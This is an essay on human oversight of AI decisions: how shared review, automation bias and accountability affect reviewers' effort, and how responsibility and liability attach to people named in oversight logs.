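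A role can identify someone if only one person holds it at a time and outsiders can find out who that was. Anthropic's framework comes close to naming a person because it refers to the chief executive, and anyone can look up who held that post on a given date. The terms "leadership" and "governance bodies" don't point to a particular person. To attribute a particular release to the chief executive, an investigator would still need a record of the decision.

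AI companies usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. OpenAI's April 2025 card for its o3 and o4-mini models reported that the company's Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the results and determined that neither model reached the "High" risk threshold. The card did not list the group's members or how each of them had voted.

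Ojewale and colleagues propose that developers log much more than this, including approvals to begin large-scale training, exceptions for particular data sources, and the decision to release each version. The log would probably stay inside the company, but a regulator or court could ask for it. It might be the only way to find out that a member of an advisory group had argued against a release.

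## Whether shared review weakens effort, and whether naming people restores it

AI developers have groups review a model before its release, and the EU AI Act requires two people to check a face match, because one person may notice what another has missed. But people may take less care when they know someone else is checking. If so, an organisation could double the number of reviewers named in its oversight records and catch hardly any more errors. Reviewers might try harder if they knew the record would identify them, and psychologists have tested parts of that idea.

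### Three effects that are easily confused

Diffusion of responsibility affects whether anyone acts. The idea goes back to John Darley and Bibb Latané, who reported in 1968 that students who overheard what sounded like a seizure were less likely to get help if they believed others could hear it too. The idea predicts that at the bank with the three analysts, an alert sent to all three will go unanswered more often than an alert sent to one, because each can assume a colleague will take it.

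Social loafing occurs when people who have started a task put less effort into it in a team than they would alone. Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, reviews the research in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024). In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Analysts who loafed would still answer their alerts but check each payment less thoroughly.

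People can show automation bias even when they work alone. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, half of them with an automated aid that alerted them to events that needed a response. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for the others.

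| Effect | What the bank's analysts would do | Comparison that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Leave more alerts unanswered | Alerts sent to one analyst or to all three |
| Social loafing | Check each payment less thoroughly | The same analysts working alone or with a colleague |
| Automation bias | Accept more of the AI's mistakes | The same payments with and without a recommendation |

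The effects can overlap, because people may treat software as a colleague. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, extends the idea of diffusion of responsibility to tasks that people share with automated systems. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors. This is only a correlation, and some students may have blamed the aid after noticing they had done badly.

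### What a second reviewer should add

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 errors and a reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving 300. If a second reviewer works independently and also catches 70%, that person will find 210 of the remaining 300. Together they catch 910, or 91%:

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

If the second reviewer catches only 40% of what the first one missed, the pair catches 820 errors, or 82%:

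0.7 + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.82

The second reviewer is still useful, but adds 12 percentage points instead of 21.

Reviewers who share a blind spot could also produce the lower figure, even if neither is lazy. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors are so well hidden that neither reviewer can see them, and each reviewer catches 700 of the other 800. Each then has a success rate of 70% while working as hard as ever. But the first reviewer's 300 misses include all 200 hidden errors, so the second finds only about 88 of those 300. Together they catch 79%, and motivating them would not help much because neither can see the hidden errors.

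Loafing would have to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second reviewer. If both reviewers slackened equally but still missed errors independently, each would have to go from catching 70% of errors to about 45% before the pair did no better than one careful person. In some experiments, though, adding a partner brought no clear benefit.

### Two people watching a chemical plant

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in a simulated control room. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and monitored an automated process. Some did all three tasks alone. Others believed they shared the monitoring with a partner at the next workstation, but were solely responsible for the other two tasks. The automation made 144 decisions over about 48 minutes, and checking one properly required opening two readings.

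People working alone fully checked an average of 112 decisions, while those in pairs checked 85 each. Together, each pair covered an average of 125 decisions, counting any that either partner had checked, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two people working independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137, so loafing may have eliminated roughly half of the expected gain. The study had too few participants to establish whether any gain remained.

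The pairs did best at the start but had lost most of their lead after about eight minutes, because people working alone began checking more while those in pairs checked slightly less. This is worrying for anyone who reviews AI outputs for a whole shift, although 48 minutes is too short to tell whether the trend would continue.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught. Cymek's follow-up, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), included failures. People who worked in pairs and expected the researchers to judge only the team's performance each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person.

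Skitka also found no benefit from a second person in a flight experiment that compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, pairs missed it as often as individuals did. Pairs were also just as likely to follow the aid's wrong instructions, even though they knew that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. Participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, and only the pilots could press the buttons. Skitka did not measure effort, so the result could reflect loafing, shared trust in the aid or a busy co-pilot.

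These students also did no better when the word "Verify" was added to each instruction or when they were told that they must check. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but students still missed as many unannounced events.

Adding more people could make oversight less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan that assumes each additional person makes individuals about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, two or three people do better than one, but a large enough group does worse.

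### Checking one after the other

Reviewers often check the same work in sequence, as when one nurse calculates a dose and another repeats the calculation. The organisation can show the second reviewer the first one's answer or hide it. In earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey on quality control in a simulated chemical plant, second inspectors checked much less when they could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner. When the ratings were hidden, neither inspector reduced their effort. Under both arrangements, pairs found more defects than people working alone.

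A second reviewer's effort also depends on how good the first seems. In a 1997 experiment that Cymek reviews, people proofreading a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people following a less reliable colleague did not. This is a problem for AI oversight, because reviewers have good reason to relax when a system is nearly always right, yet their job is to catch its rare mistakes.

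Cymek's 2024 experiments used a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them, and had to avoid marking the letter F. They moved a small window over each image to sharpen it, so the software could record how long and how much they searched.

In one experiment with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see the first inspectors' marks. Neither first nor second inspectors searched for less time or covered less of the images than people working alone. When Cymek combined the results of first and second inspectors into pairs, the pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone. This was slightly more than two independent solo inspectors should find together. The pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole experiment compared with 1.6 for people working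 alone.

In the other experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Software had actually placed the marks, correctly marking every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter.

| Measure | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search time per image | 7.6 s | 8.9 s | 7.0 s |
| Targets found in the last quarter, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
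| False alarms over the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Loafing is usually defined by comparing people in a team with people working alone, so this is not clear evidence of it. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than solo ones, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. First inspectors may have taken longer because they expected a colleague to see their marks.

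The combined pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, compared with 36% for people working alone. This is encouraging, but nobody in either experiment worked with a partner. Cymek paired people's results afterwards, so the figures show what two separate searches can find between them. They do not show how a second inspector would respond to a real colleague's marks, which would have been far less reliable than the scripted ones because real first inspectors found fewer than half of the targets.

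Competing tasks may explain why people loafed more in the chemical plant. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) review research on complacency, the failure to monitor automation closely enough, and conclude that it may arise only when other tasks compete for attention. The plant operators had two other tasks, while the image inspectors had none. But the experiments also differed in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

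Results from real screening programmes are mixed. Among the studies Cymek reviews, some found that two radiologists detect slightly more cancers than one, others found no difference, and one found that false alarms outweighed the gain. In a Dutch study, hiding the first reading from the second reader led to marginally more detected cancers and slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort directly, so they cannot show how much the radiologists loafed.

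### Two people and one face match

Under the AI Act's two-person rule, either verifier can stop a false face match. The image experiments give the rule some support, because two separate searches found many more targets than one. The plant experiments suggest that the benefit could disappear if the verifiers have other work and don't expect anyone to check their individual performance. A control room operator who also watches twenty cameras and answers the radio would be in much the same position as the students in the plant experiments.

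The Act requires the two people to verify the match "separately", which could mean no more than that each person makes their own check. A deployer would do better to hide the first verdict until the second person has entered theirs. This takes almost no effort and prevents the second verifier from just agreeing with a trusted colleague. The log should also keep both verdicts and their times.

Even when the first verdict is hidden, both verifiers still depend on the AI because they start from its proposed match between two faces. A close enough resemblance may fool them both, like the 200 hidden errors in the earlier calculation. One remedy would be to show each verifier several similar faces without indicating which one the system had chosen. If both picked the same face, their agreement would be better evidence than if both had simply confirmed the system's choice.

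Requiring two confirmations also means missing more true matches. If each verifier correctly confirms 90% of true matches and they err independently, both will confirm only 81%. A stadium may accept that a few more banned fans get in, but police searching for a kidnapped child might not accept missing more matches, which may be one reason the Act allows an exception for law enforcement.

### A name in the log and a review of the work

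Psychologists have long suspected that people make less effort in groups because nobody can tell who did what. In 1981, Kipling Williams, Stephen Harkins and Bibb Latané tested this by asking people to cheer as loudly as they could. People kept up their effort in a group if they believed the researchers could measure how loud each person was, but made less effort, even when cheering alone, if they believed nobody could ever measure it.

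In that experiment, being identifiable also meant that someone could judge your performance. An oversight record can separate the two, because a company may store every reviewer's name and never examine any individual's work. The 2016 plant experiment came close to this. The software logged each participant's actions, so the researchers could tell who had checked what. But they had told the pairs that only team performance would count, and people in pairs checked less.

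In the 2018 follow-up, some of the people working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and the pairs now had an advantage. Expecting this feedback was enough to produce the effect, without any mention of a penalty.

Together these experiments suggest that expecting individual evaluation affects people's effort more than having their names in a file. The evidence is not entirely consistent, because participants in Cymek's experiment with hidden marks also knew that only the pair's combined performance would count, yet they did not loaf. People may work hard without individual evaluation if the task has their full attention or they take pride in it.

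At the bank, Dana Okoro's user name appears on every payment she approves. If her manager looks only at how many payments the team clears each day, the name gives her little extra reason to check them carefully. A monthly summary of the mistakes she caught and missed would be closer to what worked in the experiment.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites an earlier review which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn, before making a decision, that they will have to justify themselves, and when they do not know their audience. A recorded name may help investigators find the right person after a loss, but it cannot have made that person more careful unless they expected someone to look.

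### Whether accountability reduces automation bias

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces people's errors when they work with an automated aid. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions.

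Wilkins found only one other published study of accountability in people supervising automation, by Shah and Bliss in 2017. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

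An authority figure was present in both experiments, but people approving AI outputs at a desk seldom have one with them. Wilkins therefore had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in how many resources they shared, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the interview from that of being recorded, because the groups differed in both.

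In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, perhaps because professionals who know that lives depend on them gain little from an experimenter's reminder. When the researchers looked again at the data, they found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers did not assign that feeling at random, so more careful pilots may have been more likely to report it.

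Accountability can also push people towards the wrong decision when those they answer to want something other than good practice. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people who anticipate what a third party wants may make worse decisions. A reviewer whose manager dislikes delays may approve too much, and a radiologist who fears a lawsuit may follow up false alarms.

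### Judging the method or the result

An organisation that evaluates reviewers individually must choose what to evaluate. Process accountability means judging how someone reached a decision, such as which documents they read and what reasons they gave. Outcome accountability means judging whether the decision turned out to be right.

Most earlier laboratory research supported holding people accountable for how they make decisions rather than for the results. People who had to answer only for results tended to think in less complex ways and to stick with failing investments. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, suspected that these findings depended on short, stable tasks with known solutions. They tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants and questions such as whether North Korea would test a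 long-range missile by a given date.

The researchers randomly assigned people to answer for their process, their accuracy or both. Half of the process score came from behaviour, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many links they included in their explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of those explanations. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125.

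| What people answered for | Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, but the difference was modest. On a question with two possible answers, someone would score 0.277 by giving the correct answer a probability of about 63%, and 0.330 by giving it about 59%. Under process accountability, people had to explain their thinking, and they did more to help others improve their forecasts.

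The tournament suited outcome accountability because participants learned how their questions had turned out about three times a month on average. Reviewers of AI outputs often wait much longer or never find out. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer years later, and a bank that blocks a payment may never discover whether it was legitimate. If results arrive too late to learn from, the organisation has to rely more on process accountability.

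Process scores are easy to game once people know what they measure. The tournament's organisers explained the general method but kept the exact behavioural measures secret. If a hospital told its doctors that it counted opened documents, some would probably open every document without reading them. Having colleagues assess a random sample of explanations would be harder to game, but it would take time they could spend reviewing cases.

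Counting overrides would be an especially poor way to judge reviewers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a November experiment on AI advice, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. Changing how the advice was presented affected how often people followed it but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Rewarding reviewers for frequent overrides could therefore increase disagreement with the AI without improving accuracy.

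*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to avoid the long wait for results. A reliance drill plants mistakes in AI advice and tests whether someone can recognise them, so the result is available immediately. The drill should also score responses to correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise appear perfect. It must stop a planted mistake from taking effect if the reviewer misses it, which is easy with a fictitious payment but harder with a real patient's prescription.

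### From the laboratory to a hospital or bank

None of these experiments followed named people reviewing a working AI system over months. Most used students for an hour or so, on unfamiliar tasks in which mistakes harmed nobody. Professionals are trained and have their reputations and their patients or customers to consider, so they may loaf less. The pilot study suggests they may also respond less to being made accountable.

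Some differences point the other way. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, researchers who had studied people sharing work with a robot noted that laboratory participants know they are being watched. They expected motivation to fall much more in longer shifts with routine tasks and little feedback. Wilkins also notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. Someone who checks carefully in the first week because their name is in the log may stop if nobody mentions it for a year.

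The laboratory results are therefore better evidence about which arrangements to try than about how much each will help. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict and giving people individual feedback both have experimental support and cost little. But a bank that introduces individual feedback may not catch 25% more errors just because students in a simulated plant did 25% worse without it.

A bank could run its own test without changing who reviews what. It could keep every analyst's name in the log, insert a few fictitious payments with known AI errors each week, and randomly choose half of the analysts to receive a monthly report on how many of those errors they caught. Three analysts would be too few for a meaningful result, but a bank with several hundred could compare the two groups after a month and again after a year. To test the effect of naming itself, the bank would need another group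 whose approvals were recorded only under a team code, which few compliance departments would allow.

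## When a named person is responsible

When something goes wrong, investigators will look up the name in the log, whether or not recording it makes reviewers more careful. Luis Haas approved the payment to the false Norvik Print account, but the conclusion that Haas is responsible for the loss depends on several premises, and the log may support only some of them.

### From the entry to the verdict

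Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The entry is genuine.
2. The person it identifies performed the recorded act or omission.
3. That person knew, or should have known, what was at stake.
4. That person could have changed the outcome.
5. That person had a duty to do so.

Therefore, that person is responsible for the outcome.

The first two premises establish attribution, and investigators can test them with evidence such as hash chains and door badge records. If either is false, the argument fails, as it should have when the Post Office blamed sub-postmasters for Horizon's errors.

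Most philosophical accounts of responsibility involve knowledge and power. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a reviewer is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of the situation, and self-control. A severely sleep-deprived reviewer may lack self-control even with a working stop button in front of them.

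Whether someone had a duty to act is a separate question from whether they saw a warning and could act on it. A cleaner who passes Haas's desk might see a warning on the screen and be able to press "hold", but the bank never gave the cleaner that job. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who argues that what people must answer for after a harm depends on what their role obliged them to guard against before it.

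The conclusion also needs care because a person can be answerable without being blameworthy. For Baum and colleagues, an answerable person owes others an explanation. Haas could offer a justification by showing that he followed a sound procedure and did nothing wrong. Or he could admit that he should have checked the account number but offer an excuse, such as that nobody had told him the AI agent could change it. He may be blameworthy only if he can offer neither.

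### Knowledge, power and duty

Suppose the request on Haas's phone showed a familiar supplier and an ordinary amount. He can object that he did not know the account number was one minute old, and that an investigator who already knows about the fraud can easily say he should have known.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson answers this kind of objection well in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where he argues that ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Failing to foresee the particular mistake is no excuse if the official should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Fraudsters often send false account numbers, so an experienced payments approver should expect them. If Haas could have opened the supplier's history with one tap, his ignorance is a weak excuse. If his phone gave him no way to see it, his excuse is good, and Erik Lund, who let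 the agent change account numbers without asking, has the harder questions to answer. Thompson was writing mainly about senior officials, who can usually find out more than a reviewer with a phone, so holding both to the same standard would be unfair.

A reviewer may also claim that they couldn't have changed the outcome. For example, Dana Okoro might doubt a payment but approve it because, if she refused, the request would return to the queue and a colleague would approve it. Thompson answers that if this excused her, it would excuse the colleague too, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome when no other sufficient cause was present.

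That reply does not work when a reviewer's refusal would have had no effect. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the example of a broken stop button. If the bank's software released payments whatever Okoro clicked, she would have had no power over the result, even with her approval on record.

An employer can write any duty into a job description, including work that nobody could do properly. It would be unfair to hold someone responsible for failing at an impossible task. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven discuss a partial answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let the pilot do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for a later collision, even if by then the system left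 no way to avoid it.

This replaces an impossible duty with the smaller duty to find out whether the job can be done and to speak up if it can't. That duty also has limits, because pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Designers also have a duty not to make the pilot's check impossible.

### Three hundred cases in eight hours

Suppose a recruiter, Nadia Rahman, reviews 300 rejections a day that an AI hiring tool has proposed. If she works eight hours without a break, she has an average of 96 seconds for each case, which is eighty times the disputed average at Cigna. One afternoon she confirms the rejection of a nurse whose foreign diploma the tool has mistaken for an unfinished course. The diploma was among the attachments, but she would have needed five minutes to read the whole file.

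The entry is genuine, and Rahman agrees that she made the decision. An investigator who looks only at this case will probably conclude that she should have known about the diploma, because she could have opened it and reversed the rejection. But the same reasoning applies to the other 299 files, and reading all 300 would take 25 hours.

She does have time to read some of them. If a quick look takes 30 seconds, she can spend five minutes on each of 73 files and 30 seconds on each of the other 227. So whether she should have known depends on whether the nurse's file belonged among the 73. If the tool had marked its finding as uncertain, or if Rahman's training had covered the tool's trouble with foreign diplomas, she had a reason to open the attachments. If the case looked like hundreds of correct rejections, the mistake was a predictable result of the quota, and the premise about knowledge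 fails.

The timestamps could count for or against her. If she gave every case 30 seconds and finished in two and a half hours, she can't plausibly blame the quota. If she worked steadily all day and spent longer on the cases with warnings, she used the time she had about as well as anyone could.

Rahman should still have asked whether 96 seconds was enough. If she told her manager in writing that it wasn't, and the manager kept the quota, most of the responsibility for such mistakes belongs to the manager. If she said nothing for a year, she should answer for her silence, though a new employee on probation would have a fair excuse. The hiring tool's log won't include her complaint or the decision about the quota, so an investigator has to look for both elsewhere.

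### Overseeing a drone with only one choice

Software can also take away a reviewer's options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects people's sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself. Near the end of each video, the drone had a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Ten seconds later, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action such as flying higher or landing.

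The screen always displayed six actions, but a simulated AI greyed out some of them. Depending on the group, participants could select from six, four, two or one. They could also reject every action. In the first nine videos, the one action that would save the drone was always selectable. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

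People who could select only one action felt significantly less responsible than those who could select from two, four or six. The other three groups did not differ significantly. Those with one action also felt they had less influence on the crash and less knowledge about it.

The one-action group decided faster and more accurately, but its greater accuracy is not evidence of better judgment. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, explains that the only action this group could select was always the right one in the nine videos that counted, so participants could go wrong only by rejecting it or running out of time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions, so removing bad options brought a measurable benefit only when one action remained. Faas and colleagues question whether requiring human oversight makes sense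 in that situation.

The experiment measured felt responsibility, which can differ from actual responsibility. Nobody could have saved the tenth drone, so by the argument above no participant was responsible for its crash. Participants with several options still felt more responsible than those with one, perhaps because they believed another choice would have worked. So how guilty a reviewer feels is poor evidence of what the reviewer could have prevented.

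The participants were also ordinary people recruited online, overseeing a simulated drone whose crash hurt nobody. They rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were, but did not rate an employer who might have assigned them the task. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues conclude that ratings of the AI did not change either, although their test found a significant difference.

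Oversight records should include the options a reviewer could select, because an "approved" entry is weak evidence of a decision if the only other option was to do nothing.

### When blame stops at the nearest person

Someone in Rahman's position may get the blame whatever the investigation could establish. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system rather than the person.

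One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident worse. News reports blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Plant managers had also ignored repeated problems with the filters where the accident began.

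Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention settled on them rather than on the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their situation. Even an accurate log of who shut off the pumps could have supported the same incomplete story. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies her idea to emergency medicine, describing an operator who is blamed for approving a triage category they had no means to check.

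A person can be in a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), investigators found that her distraction had impaired her response and that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was paying attention. Uber remains responsible for its own failure, but that failure does not fully excuse the driver.

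So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson called this wider difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Investigators who blame only individuals may punish people who could not have prevented the harm, but blaming only the organisation treats careful and careless employees alike.

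His remedy is first to describe the outcome more precisely. It may be impossible to find one person responsible for "the loss of €41,000" at the bank, but somebody decided that expired requests should release payments, and somebody failed to give the three analysts a rule about who should answer. Thompson accepts that these faults may add up to less than the whole harm. He therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people to watch for structural defects and correct them, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible next time. The Senior Managers regime for banks similarly assigns responsibility in advance.

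Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a way to trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid an accident at the moment it happens, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. If someone had secretly drugged his tea, that person would be responsible instead.

The two philosophers extend tracing to systems that involve many people and machines. In Baum and colleagues' summary, the tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand its capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for what it does. The condition fails if nobody at Rahman's company or its supplier understands how the hiring tool reads foreign diplomas, even if her name is on each rejection. The people who chose to use the tool anyway then bear the most responsibility. To identify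 them, an investigator needs records of purchasing decisions, test results and changes to settings, which may be years older than the disputed entry.

### Do oversight policies create scapegoats?

Some critics think that requiring human oversight makes this misplaced blame more likely. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms seem safe to use and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm to the system's operators.

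In one of Green's examples, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies blamed the people who had used the system, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had chosen to use such a system.

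A detective who knew that nearly all matches were false would have had strong reason to check this one, so the detective may well be responsible for the arrest. But the chief also knew about the error rate, could have stopped the department from using the system, and had a duty to the whole city. Several people can be responsible for the same arrest, although a log of checked matches would identify only the detective.

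Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

Defenders of oversight reply that the failures often come from bad conditions rather than a general human inability. Sterz and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They consider oversight effective only if reviewers have the power, knowledge and self-control that responsibility requires, and intend to reduce the risk. The EDPS adds practical conditions, including enough time for review and no fear of punishment for overriding the system.

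A Polish case illustrates the defenders' argument. From 2014 to 2019, employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers' failure to correct the algorithm is therefore weak evidence of what they could have done with more freedom.

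Green and the EDPS agree on more than their language suggests. Green leaves open how far oversight could improve, and the EDPS accepts that reviewers cannot make up for a defective system. They differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. Green's position is more persuasive here, because defenders of oversight can explain away any failure by blaming badly structured oversight. Requiring an agency to show beforehand that its reviewers catch errors under their normal workload would test that defence.

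### Why the organisation remains liable

Naming a reviewer does not usually relieve a company of legal liability. In many legal systems, employers must compensate people whom their employees wrongfully harm in the course of their work, a rule known in English law as vicarious liability. If Rahman's rejection of the nurse was legally wrongful, the nurse could generally bring a claim against the company. Rahman's name in the log might help that claim by showing that an employee made the decision as part of her job.

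Once the AI Act's rules for deployers apply, a company that gave Rahman too little time might breach its duty to support her, even if she made no mistakes. Her timestamped entries could then be evidence against the company.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act's division of duties between provider and deployer doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Only the provider has to enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, but the deployer controls organisational causes such as a daily quota. Provider and deployer may therefore blame each other for the same mistake. Naming Rahman in the log does not transfer either organisation's duties to her.

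Individuals can still face legal consequences. A reviewer who takes a bribe may commit a crime, and a licensed doctor may face a lawsuit or lose their licence. Companies can also hire independent contractors as reviewers, which may reduce or remove the company's own liability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that having a human in the loop can shift liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for later harm. In these cases, the person's liability comes from their conduct, profession or contract, and the log only makes them easier to find.

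### Blame, concealment and just culture

Reviewers may leave fewer traces if they are easy to identify. They might settle doubtful cases by telephone, or agree with the AI because nobody asks them to explain agreement. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they think they lack a good explanation. This is a hypothesis, but the Polish managers who feared scrutiny did suppress overrides.

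Aviation and healthcare have long faced the same problem and developed an approach called just culture. Organisations learn about many hazards from staff who have made or seen mistakes, and who may keep quiet if reporting them leads to punishment. A 2014 EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents therefore defines just culture as one in which staff are not punished for actions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training. This protection does not cover gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

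Many hospitals apply a similar distinction. Managers support someone who has made an honest slip, coach someone who has drifted into a risky shortcut, and discipline someone who has knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. They may also use a substitution test, in which they consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. Rahman's company could run this test by mixing copies of the nurse's file into other recruiters' daily 300 cases. If most of them also confirmed the rejection, punishing Rahman would achieve little, because her replacement would probably make the same mistake.

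Just culture does not require anonymous logs. Thompson criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deliberately avoiding individual blame. In his view, investigators have to identify individual errors to separate them from defects in the organisation. Likewise, if one recruiter in Rahman's department made most of the mistakes on comparable cases, that person may need training, but if the mistakes were spread evenly, the tool or the quota is a likelier cause. Nobody could tell which had happened from entries recorded only under "recruitment-team".

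Good records can also clear people. Haas would be in a much stronger position if the log proved that his phone never displayed the change of account number, and so would Rahman if the company had kept her complaint about the quota. But a log that stores only a name and a click holds the evidence against a reviewer and very little in their defence. Reviewers have good reason to object to such a log. Also recording what they saw, which options they had and how many cases were waiting would address much of their objection.

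An organisation can keep the names and still limit their use. It could replace them with codes that only investigators can trace, and tell reviewers in advance what kinds of conduct may lead to discipline. It could also run a separate, confidential channel for reporting near misses. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976, and removes the names from reports before adding them to its database. None of these measures can guarantee that reviewers' entries will stay private, because a court may order the organisation to hand over the log.
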